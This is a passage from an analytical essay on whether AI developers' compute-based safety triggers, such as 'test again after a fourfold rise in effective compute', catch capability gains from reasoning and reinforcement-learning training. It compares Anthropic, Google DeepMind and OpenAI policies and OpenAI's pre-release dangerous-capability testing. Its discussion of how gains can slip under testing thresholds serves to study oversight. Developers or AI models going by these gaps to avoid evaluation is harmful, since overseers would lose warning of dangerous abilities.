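Phi-4-reasoning's share is very low, but it leaves out some of the compute behind the model's reasoning ability. The share counts 90 training steps, with 8 attempts at each of 64 problems per step and about 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of about 460 million tokens. Microsoft had first trained the model to imitate solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia had used solutions from R1. Both companies benefited from reinforcement learning done by other developers, and their own totals include none of that compute. A count of training compute can therefore miss a gain because the gain took little compute or because it came from another model's training.

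There is only indirect evidence of how much compute o1 and o3 used for reinforcement learning. When OpenAI launched o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, in which o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI thinks the chart almost certainly covers reinforcement learning alone, because a version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little total training compute would have done very badly on AIME. Epoch AI also quotes Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working quickly to raise spending to hundreds of millions.

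Reinforcement learning compute increased tenfold from o1 to o3 in four months, only slightly longer than the three months between Anthropic's calendar-based tests. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, as Ord supposes for illustration, then the step to o3 raised total training compute by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining figure, and produced a much better model.

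### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at coding, search and many other useful tasks. OpenAI has not published either figure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to stay on the old trend.

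Epoch AI's explanation has to do with costs. Before September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, Epoch AI estimates, a developer could cut pretraining by a factor of roughly ten and still get the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched by one with $20 million and $2 million. (Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is rough and depends on the benchmark.)

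OpenAI might have done even better by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used a smaller model partly to get to market sooner, since experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, OpenAI needed more training problems than it had, and it faced pressure from competitors.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a broader trend in which the models trained with the most compute were no longer the best. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs was meanwhile growing fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by about 56 over the same period.

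Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not support this, even though Epoch AI lists them at almost the same training compute, 3.4 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP respectively. Epoch AI estimated the older model's compute from its benchmark scores, so using that estimate to show that scores had stopped tracking compute would be circular. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rests on Anthropic's remark that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

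GPT-5's lower figure also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI considers it likely that GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The 2026 analysis found that final training runs made up a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before going public. It is also unclear whether to count the compute of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one.

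Capability rose without matching growth in the compute used for the final training run, which is what most of the rules count, although overall compute did grow.

### Whether pretraining had stopped working

*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* found that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as predicted for a model with ten times as much pretraining, or slightly more. Many people had read GPT-4.5 as proof that larger models no longer improved. The prediction came from a relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores, fitted to eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released all eight within eight months in 2024, so differences between them should mostly be due to scale rather than better methods.

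On this evidence pretraining still worked as before, but developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models. GPT-4.5 was expensive both to train and to use. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, lists the model's launch price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. The notes also quote OpenAI's chief system architect saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the training run, so the company had to spread it over several. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI was dismayed that its large model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

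The reason pretraining growth slowed matters for safety policies tied to compute, because that growth could resume. Compute would have permanently lost its value as a warning sign if larger models had stopped getting better. But if developers had only found methods that temporarily gave larger gains for the same spending, they could return to scaling pretraining once those gains ran out, and training compute could again track capability.

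### How scores rise with each kind of compute

Whether it runs out depends on how quickly performance improves as developers add more reinforcement learning. The best public evidence is still the pair of charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement that plot AIME performance against reinforcement learning compute and against inference compute. Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor, and on both the points lie close to a straight line.

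In Ord's reading of these charts, a hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000x instead of 100x. In general, Ord estimates that matching the improvement from multiplying inference by *k* requires multiplying reinforcement learning by about *k*².

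The chart from o3's launch fits this fairly well, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts for a tenfold difference in training (3² is about 10). A similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 is weaker evidence, because OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, and Ord infers a further tenfold increase from the same gap that the increase is meant to explain.

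Reinforcement learning is so inefficient partly because the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single score, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction on every token. Ord puts the information gained per operation at less than a ten-thousandth of that in pretraining. Longer answers may also contribute. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps.

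Ord extends the estimate to pretraining. Earlier research suggests that it takes about 1,000 times as much inference to match a 100-fold increase in training, the usual gap between GPT generations. Squaring 1,000 gives the millionfold increase in reinforcement learning needed to match one such jump. Ord estimates that developers had already achieved something like that increase by October 2025, and that it had at most doubled the total cost of training because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would be impossible for the foreseeable future.

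In its February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, and that more inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task that a model can already solve sometimes. But it disputes the slope estimated from OpenAI's charts. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts have few points, and the company had little reason to make its reinforcement learning efficient while the whole stage was cheap. Epoch AI also cites a study of reinforcement learning scaling laws in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. That study used much less compute than o1 or o3, so its result may not apply to them.

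If this slope doubled, a developer would need half as many factors of ten. The 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold, and the millionfold increase for a GPT-sized jump would become a thousandfold. Those increases would still be expensive, but possible.

Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 is even further from Ord's estimate. It claimed that tripling post-training compute could bring at least as much gain as tripling pretraining compute. By Ord's numbers, tripling reinforcement learning compute would help only about as much as a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining compute (the cube root of 3). Both estimates are based on limited data, and they may describe different stages, since the first applications of a new method often bring the largest gains. Developers can't use either estimate to reliably predict how dangerous the next model will be from the amount of compute used to build it.

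Inference scaling is better documented, but its gains are less uniform than Ord's rule suggests. Ord acknowledges that some combinations of model and benchmark level off before 80%, and Ruiloba Portilla found such flattening in every release period. The o3 preview gained only 12 percentage points from 172 times the compute, though it started at 76% and had little room to improve.

The other disagreement is about how long high inference costs last. Ord expects further progress to need ever more tokens per answer, which users pay for each time. Epoch AI agrees that the first users of a new capability may pay a lot, but estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about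 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI adds that such figures may overstate the ability of small models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

The main argument for treating the cheap phase as temporary is simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer keeps its pretraining fixed and increases reinforcement learning tenfold. The effect on the total depends on how large the reinforcement learning stage already was:

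| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09x |
| 10% | 1.8x |
| 50% | 4x |
| 100% | 5.5x |

At first, the improvement adds little to the developer's total training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the same improvement multiplies the total by 5.5. Even if the developer counted every operation, a trigger set at a fourfold increase in total compute would not fire on a tenfold rise in reinforcement learning until that stage had reached half the size of pretraining. After that point, this kind of progress would start to show up in total compute again.

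In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that if the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with that of the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then slow to that of training compute as a whole, which was increasing roughly fourfold a year. A shortage of suitable problems could slow it sooner.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have got there first. Its Grok 3 was already among the largest models, at more than 10^26 FLOP according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining. Ord, who describes the chart, thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this level by October 2025 but were probably not far from it. A chart in a launch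 video is thin evidence for an exact ratio, but it does suggest that the tiny shares of R1's time no longer held for every developer.

The clearest claim from 2026 concerns a more specialised model, Composer 1.5, from the programming-tool company Cursor. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model and used more compute for it than had gone into pretraining that base. The article also claims that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at the leading laboratories in general, and cites R1 as one example. R1 is a poor example because its reinforcement learning used only a few per cent of the compute of its pretraining.

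Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and others, likewise says that most of its own work is now on reinforcement learning (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). But Scale AI sells that service, and its orders do not show how its customers divide their compute.

Pretraining also appears to have begun growing again. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed the problems holding back its pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, from 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about four times its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it labels the estimate speculative. In September 2025, Epoch also expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was about to bring many more chips online and scaling up reinforcement learning would soon take much more compute.

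As of October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the split of training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning for their current flagship models, or training curves that would show whether the slope has improved since o3. When a new model does much better than the last, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the developer enlarged the pretraining run, extended the reinforcement learning, trained on another model's answers or allowed more tokens per question.

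## Effective compute and whether it can express a reasoning gain

Effective compute was supposed to put different kinds of improvement on one scale. If it does, a developer can still apply a rule such as "test again after a fourfold rise" to a model that improved through reinforcement learning. That depends on what the developer measures, which the companies' definitions left partly open.

Besides raw training compute, the concept depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets out of each operation. Efficiency rises with better training methods and better data, and researchers express each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the multiple of compute that would have helped as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an introduction to the subject from February 2026, gives the usual formula:

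effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

In principle, successive gains multiply. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei's remark that leading companies frequently find improvements worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. Eight 1.2x improvements would multiply to 4.3x, enough to set off a trigger set at a fourfold increase in effective compute with no growth in raw compute.

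### What the companies agreed to measure

In 2023 Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures of a model's capabilities, such as cross-entropy loss on a test set. To calculate this loss, a developer runs the model on text that was not in its training data, records the probability it assigned to each actual next token, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The loss is convenient because it falls smoothly as pretraining compute grows.

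Loss is a poor measure of reasoning, though. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct final answers, which doesn't directly train the model to predict ordinary text better. A model's score in competition mathematics could therefore rise greatly while its loss hardly changed. Although the 2023 definition included improvements in fine-tuning, a developer that used Anthropic's example measure would have missed most of the gain from reasoning training.

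The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect a month after OpenAI announced o1, came closer. Its glossary defines effective compute as a metric based on scaling trends that accounts for both FLOP and algorithmic improvements. A footnote defines a *K*-fold increase more exactly, as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the developer would get by multiplying the baseline model's training compute by *K*. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science, instead of loss on general text.

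But it planned to track this number during pretraining, before reasoning training begins, and to count fine-tuning and better elicitation separately, in calendar time. This leaves it unclear which measure applies to reasoning training. Reasoning training is a kind of fine-tuning, which suggests calendar time, but the fourfold rule applied to any new or existing model that did notably better on automated tests, as a finished reasoning model would.

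An appendix to the same policy quantifies these improvements. To define a dangerous acceleration of AI research, Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024: 4.2x from more compute, 2.8x from algorithmic efficiency and 3x from post-training enhancements. It called the last figure an "informal estimate". At 3x a year, six months of post-training progress would be worth about 1.7x, and a single new technique worth 10x would equal about two years of progress.

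Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the footnote's wording unchanged in May 2025, eight months after o1's announcement. In the footnote, Anthropic still admitted that tracking effective compute was "an open research question" and that it might replace the metric.

Google DeepMind described effective compute as a measure of model performance that uses scaling laws, which are fitted relationships between performance and training resources. The company did not specify which kind of performance.

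| | Measure | Improvements after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | capabilities, for example cross-entropy loss | part of the definition, but loss mostly misses reasoning gains |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | performance on relevant tasks, tracked during pretraining | counted separately by calendar time |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | performance, converted through scaling laws | fine-tuning progress counted separately, in months |

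All three definitions are based on performance, so none rules out a gain from reasoning in principle. To count such a gain, a developer has to convert the better score into a multiple of compute.

### How to convert a score into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the conversion in four steps, three months after Anthropic published its first policy:

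1. Train an ordinary model as efficiently as possible with compute *C* and measure its score.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute that also has the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that an ordinary model would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

The third step is the difficult one because it can require training a much larger model just for the comparison, though sometimes a suitable model already exists. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, researchers had a 6-billion-parameter model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and trained a second copy to pick the best. Together, the two copies beat an ordinary 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26x. Training the second copy used about 0.05% of the original training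 compute, but each answer took 200 times as much inference compute.

When no such comparison is available, a researcher fits a curve to the scores of ordinary models trained with different amounts of compute, then finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the enhanced model's score.

Davidson and colleagues looked at fourteen enhancements from the research literature, including tools, prompts, agents and fine-tuning. On some benchmark, most matched the gain from more than 5x the training compute, and many matched the gain from more than 20x, usually using less than 1% of the original training compute. Asking a model to think step by step matched the gain from more than 9x on many benchmarks and needed no training. By the end of 2023, published evidence therefore showed that a technique that took little compute could produce a larger gain than the interval between two tests. Google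 DeepMind chose its sixfold interval five months later.

The figures were too erratic to build into a rule, however. For one combination of mathematical fine-tuning and majority voting, a straight-line fit gave a gain of 1,200,000x on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 6x on GSM8K, a set of easier ones. Davidson and colleagues called some of these results implausibly high. A huge gain can mean that the technique is very good, or that larger ordinary models barely improve on that test, so that matching even a modest improvement would take an enormous amount of compute. Researchers also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their method does best.

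### The gain from reasoning training

Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models in August 2025. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided that by its compute estimate for GPT-4o. The result on GPQA Diamond was about 9x.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on the hardest MATH problems and a mock version of AIME, using several OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x. Epoch thought the reasoning models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. Some later work cites the tenfold figure without its range. Ruiloba Portilla, for instance, writes that an ordinary model would need 10 times more training compute to match a reasoning model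 on these benchmarks.

Epoch AI calls parts of its method "quite suspicious". Each curve has few points. The newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates how much compute raised their scores. The estimate of how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1 is therefore probably too low. It is also uncertain which models to compare, since o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The Claude figures depend on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, and on an estimate of the older model's compute from benchmark scores.

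DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have the advantage of sharing a base, but Epoch AI had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve. It also points out that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, built on the previous base model. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, so the gap between it and R1 may understate the full gain from that training.

The evidence supports a large gain on mathematics and science tests, probably larger than the 2x, 4x and 6x intervals in the companies' policies. It doesn't support a precise figure, and it provides little information about other kinds of task.

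### A worked conversion

A developer might train a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, test it for dangerous abilities, and then give it reinforcement learning using 5% as much compute, or 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It might then measure a gain of 10x in mathematics but 1.5x in another domain, such as advice on laboratory work.

| Measure | New total | Rise since last test | 2x rule | 4x rule | 6x rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
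| Raw compute | 5.25 × 10^25 | 1.05x | no test | no test | no test |
| Effective compute, mathematics | 5 × 10^26 | 10x | test | test | test |
| Effective compute, other domain | 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.5x | no test | no test | no test |

Raw compute alone would show almost no change. To trigger a fourfold rule by that measure, the developer would have to use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning, 60 times as much as it did.

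Under Anthropic's plan to combine several datasets, the overall gain depends on how each is weighted. If the developer gives the two domains equal weight and averages on a logarithmic scale, the gain is √(10 × 1.5), or 3.9x, just below the fourfold threshold for testing. With 60% of the weight on mathematics, the gain is 4.7x, which is above the threshold. Anthropic did not publish any weights in its policies, so an outsider could not have repeated the calculation. A developer could avoid the problem by testing whenever any single domain passes the threshold. That would lead to more tests, but a weak result in one domain could no longer offset a strong result in another.

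### How the benchmark and the inference budget change the answer

The 10x and 1.5x figures are hypothetical, but real gains differ just as widely. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the longest thinking time, gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at, and OpenAI reportedly found minimal gains in personal writing and editing. The models of 2026 are still uneven. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. On the software engineering version, it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

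None of the benchmarks behind the tenfold estimate measures a dangerous ability. Epoch AI expects larger gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer. If that is right, hacking should benefit more than laboratory biology, because a program can check whether a break-in worked but not whether a culture grew. This is only a guess, and a developer would still have to measure the gains.

The amount of inference matters as much as the choice of test. Epoch AI tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement by comparing the model with extended thinking on and off. It found that the two contributed about equally. If the total gain is 10x, an even split on a logarithmic scale gives each about 3.2x. The same model would then trigger only the twofold rule with extended thinking off, and all three rules with it on. Even the 3.2x attributed to training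 includes some extra inference, because with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor.

There is no standard rate for converting tokens into training compute either. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released together, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more per token. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several mental skills, found similar differences between kinds of task. When models went from a low to a medium thinking budget, their ability rose by 0.42 logits on spatial and intuitive tasks but only 0.17 on tasks about following constraints. For a problem that a model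 solves half the time, those gains would raise its success rate to roughly 60% and 54%. GPT 5.4 Pro gained practically nothing from its highest setting.

Most of the gain can even disappear when a model is allowed more attempts. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They chose chess because a program can check every move and because it was feasible to train many models from scratch. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in one attempt. But for all except the smallest models, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Reinforcement learning was therefore worth a good deal of extra pretraining when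 measured with one attempt, but little or no extra pretraining when measured with 16.

This matters for the companies' own tests, because Anthropic's early autonomy tasks counted as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. Under such a rule, a base model may pass many tasks that it usually fails, which makes reasoning training seem to add less. That is arguably the right result if an attacker can try many times and see which attempt worked, but it is misleading if the attacker gets one chance or can't recognise a good answer. Shen and colleagues also found that on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, so giving a base model more attempts would not have revealed everything.

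### Where the curve runs out

A strong reasoning model may score higher than any ordinary model on the curve, and the researcher then has to extend the curve beyond the data. Suppose that on some benchmark the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of 7.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, and that the base model, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, scores 50%. The curve then gives these results:

| Score of the reasoning model | Compute an ordinary model would need | Gain |
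|---|---|---|
| 88% | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10x |
| 95% | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 30x |
| 98% | 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 88x |
| 99% | 9.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 198x |

Between the last two rows, one more correct answer per hundred more than doubles the estimate. This error does little harm the first time, because any of these gains would trigger a test, but later gains are harder to detect. On this curve, a fourfold gain raises a model's score from 50% to 77%, which is easy to notice, but it raises a score of 98% only to 99.4%. On a test of 100 questions, a developer could not tell that increase from luck. Once models have nearly mastered a benchmark, the trigger stops working on it, and the developer needs harder questions and a new curve for ordinary models on those questions.

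For large gains, the "equivalent" compute can also be purely hypothetical. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

The gain may also vary with scale. *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that the definition then becomes ambiguous, because a developer can ask either how much more compute an ordinary model would need to match the enhanced one or how much less the enhanced model would need to match the ordinary one.

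Suppose an ordinary model scores 50 and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while an enhanced model scores 60 and gains 15. Under the first definition, the enhancement is worth 10x, because the ordinary model would need ten times the compute to score 60. Under the second, it is worth 4.6x, because the enhanced model would score 50 with 4.6 times less compute. A rule with a sixfold threshold would therefore be triggered only under the first definition. Anthropic's footnote uses the first definition, while Google DeepMind's is ambiguous.

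Epoch AI found that published estimates of the field's yearly progress in pretraining efficiency ranged from 1.1x to 300x. Its own best guess, including post-training, was 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lay between 2x and 50x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, compared benchmark scores with training compute and estimated 60x a year. If raw compute stayed constant, a fourfold trigger would fire once every two years at 2x a year and about every four months at 50x. A company can get a better estimate by running controlled experiments on its own models, but outsiders would have trouble checking it.

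### A trigger known only after testing

A developer can plan its tests around raw compute, but it can measure a compute-equivalent gain only by running the improved model on benchmarks. By then, staff may already be using the model. A 10x gain would also exceed the sixfold safety buffer that Anthropic originally aimed for.

Anthropic's 2024 policy more or less accepted this. It divided testing into a preliminary assessment with automated benchmarks and a comprehensive assessment, which it required if the preliminary one showed a fourfold rise in effective compute. Effective compute had become a test result used to decide whether to test further. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it gives no warning before training.

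The same policy also used effective compute to decide when to pause. If a model required the stricter ASL-3 security measures and these were not ready, Anthropic would not train another of equal or greater capability. It would compare the new model with the old one during pretraining and stop if the new one reached "1x or more in Effective Compute". With reasoning models, this comparison is uneven because the old model has had reasoning training and the new one has not. If the old model owes a tenfold gain to reinforcement learning, the new base model would need about ten times the old one's pretraining compute to match it. The new model could therefore finish pretraining without triggering the pause, then overtake the old one soon after its own reasoning training began. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to compare the two base models or add the new model's expected gain in advance.

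Adding the expected gain may be possible. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could use a model's pretraining loss to predict its one-attempt score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Within the range they studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a fixed amount to the score, and this amount was larger for models pretrained on more data. They saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. A developer could use relationships like these to forecast the reasoning gain before starting reinforcement learning, and schedule a test. But the most pretraining compute used in the main chess sweep was 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of what the largest language models use. And nobody has published a comparable relationship for a dangerous ability.

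### The case for measuring performance

Despite these faults, a performance-based measure is the only reason the companies' compute rules could apply to reasoning models. In the worked example, counting operations would have shown a rise of 1.05x, which is too small to reach any reasonable interval. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had defined effective compute broadly enough in 2023 and 2024 that a developer who took the definition seriously could count a technique nobody had yet announced.

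An imprecise measure can still be useful. If a developer's estimate may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a true gain of 10x will appear as something between 5x and 20x, so a rule that requires testing at a fourfold gain will always be triggered. A true gain of 3x will appear as anything from 1.5x to 6x, so the rule may or may not be triggered. Crude measurement can therefore catch a sudden leap on the tested tasks, which is the case that matters most, but it will be unreliable for ordinary improvements. A developer can compensate by setting a lower threshold for testing, though this will lead to some unnecessary tests.

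A developer has to run benchmarks anyway, so it could simply test again whenever a score rises by a certain amount, without converting scores into compute. The one real advantage of converting them is that scores on different tests become comparable, since a ten-point difference means much more on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. But this requires a reliable curve relating scores to compute for each test, and reasoning models are moving into the region where the curves are least reliable.

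The defence also assumes that the developer tests the finished model on tasks related to the danger and allows it long answers. Anthropic's footnote required relevant tasks, but the company planned to track effective compute during pretraining. A company that followed only that plan would have recorded the base model's effective compute and relied on tests scheduled by date to detect the reasoning gain.

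## Whether the rules would have fired on the first reasoning models

OpenAI tested each of its first reasoning models for dangerous abilities before releasing it, although in one important case it tested a different version from the one it released. This does not show that its compute rule worked, because a company about to launch a product has reason to test it however much compute went into it. It also does not show that the tests came early enough, since staff may use a model for months before customers do.

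Most of the public evidence is in OpenAI's system cards, the test reports that the company publishes around the time it releases a model. The cards are fairly clear about which models OpenAI tested and what it found, but they contain incomplete information about when it ran the tests and almost none about whether growth in compute played any part in the decision to test.

### What OpenAI's framework required

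o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, o1 on 5 December and o3-mini on 31 January 2025. Deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, followed in February. OpenAI released all four under its beta framework of December 2023, whose clauses apply to o1 as follows:

| Clause | Was a test of o1 due? |
|---|---|
| More than a twofold rise in effective compute | no by raw compute, yes by performance |
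| "Non-trivial capability change" | yes |
| "Major algorithmic breakthrough" | yes, if OpenAI considered reasoning training a breakthrough |
| Evaluation of every frontier model | yes |

(The last promise comes from the summary of the framework that Mowshowitz quotes.)

The twofold rule is the one that might not have fired. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that raw compute had probably grown less than 1.2x since GPT-4o, so no test was due if growth is measured by raw compute. But the gain of about 9x on graduate-level science questions is slightly more than three doublings, so if growth is measured by performance, OpenAI should have tested three times between GPT-4o and o1.

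OpenAI never defined effective compute, so it could have defended either reading. In October 2023 OpenAI wrote that the framework would govern increasing capabilities whether they came from scale, better algorithms or "other optimizations". That statement favours the performance reading, though it describes the framework as a whole, not the twofold rule.

If Ord's illustrative figures are roughly right, a rule based on raw compute would also have registered almost no change between o1 and o3. On those figures, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would have raised total training compute by only 9%. Yet the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the step from o1 to o3 as its example of a "generational model improvement". The framework gives four weeks as the time for such an improvement at five times the normal pace, which implies that it normally took about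 20 weeks.

OpenAI dated this second version 15 April 2025 and released o3 the next day. Its list of what to test no longer mentions growth in compute. The list covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any internal-only agents that substantially advance the state of the art. So OpenAI no longer had a compute trigger when it released o3. But much of o3's development took place under the old framework, since the preview that ARC Prize tested already existed in December 2024.

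### What prompted the tests

In each of its cards for o1, o3-mini and deep research, OpenAI says it ran tests "throughout model training and development, including a final sweep before model launch". A planned release clearly prompted the final sweep. The earlier tests may have followed doublings of effective compute, a fixed schedule, or someone's judgement that the model had improved. OpenAI does not give their dates or relate them to compute.

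There is no public evidence that the compute rule caused OpenAI to test any reasoning model. The duty to test before a release is enough to explain every result the company published. The rule may still have played a part, since companies rarely explain their internal schedules. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish its estimates of effective compute and the dates of its tests.

Tests during development matter for dangers inside the company, such as theft of the weights. For o3, OpenAI (2025) reports automated tests during training, on "intermediate post-trained checkpoints" (saved versions of a model still in development) and on the candidates for launch. But outsiders cannot tell whether the December preview was one of those checkpoints, or how long employees had been using any of them before OpenAI tested it.

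According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, dated 25 February 2025, the company tested deep research before offering it to Pro subscribers, then tested it further before extending access to others. Deep research was the first model that OpenAI had rated Medium for cybersecurity. The company apparently tested it in time, but this sequence implies that Pro subscribers were already using the agent when the card made the rating public.

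### Which version OpenAI tested

A test before release is of limited use if the developer goes on improving the model afterwards. OpenAI's practice varied:

| Model | Version used in the dangerous-capability tests | Was it the released version? |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | a "near-final" checkpoint | no |
| o3-mini | the launched model, except in two persuasion tests with human participants | mostly |
| Deep research | the launched model, and a research version without safety training | yes |
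| o3 | intermediate checkpoints, with a final automated round on launch candidates | for the automated tests, apparently yes |

OpenAI (2025) also used a near-final version of o3-mini for red teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke unsafe behaviour. It judged that the results still held because later changes were small and the base model was the same.

The o1 card caused a public dispute. When OpenAI (2024) published it on 5 December, readers noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on some tests. One set of tests used tasks from hacking contests, in which the model must break into a vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Given 12 attempts at each task, o1 completed 46% of the high-school-level tasks, 13% of the college-level tasks and 13% of the professional-level tasks. o1-preview completed 50%, 25% and 16%.

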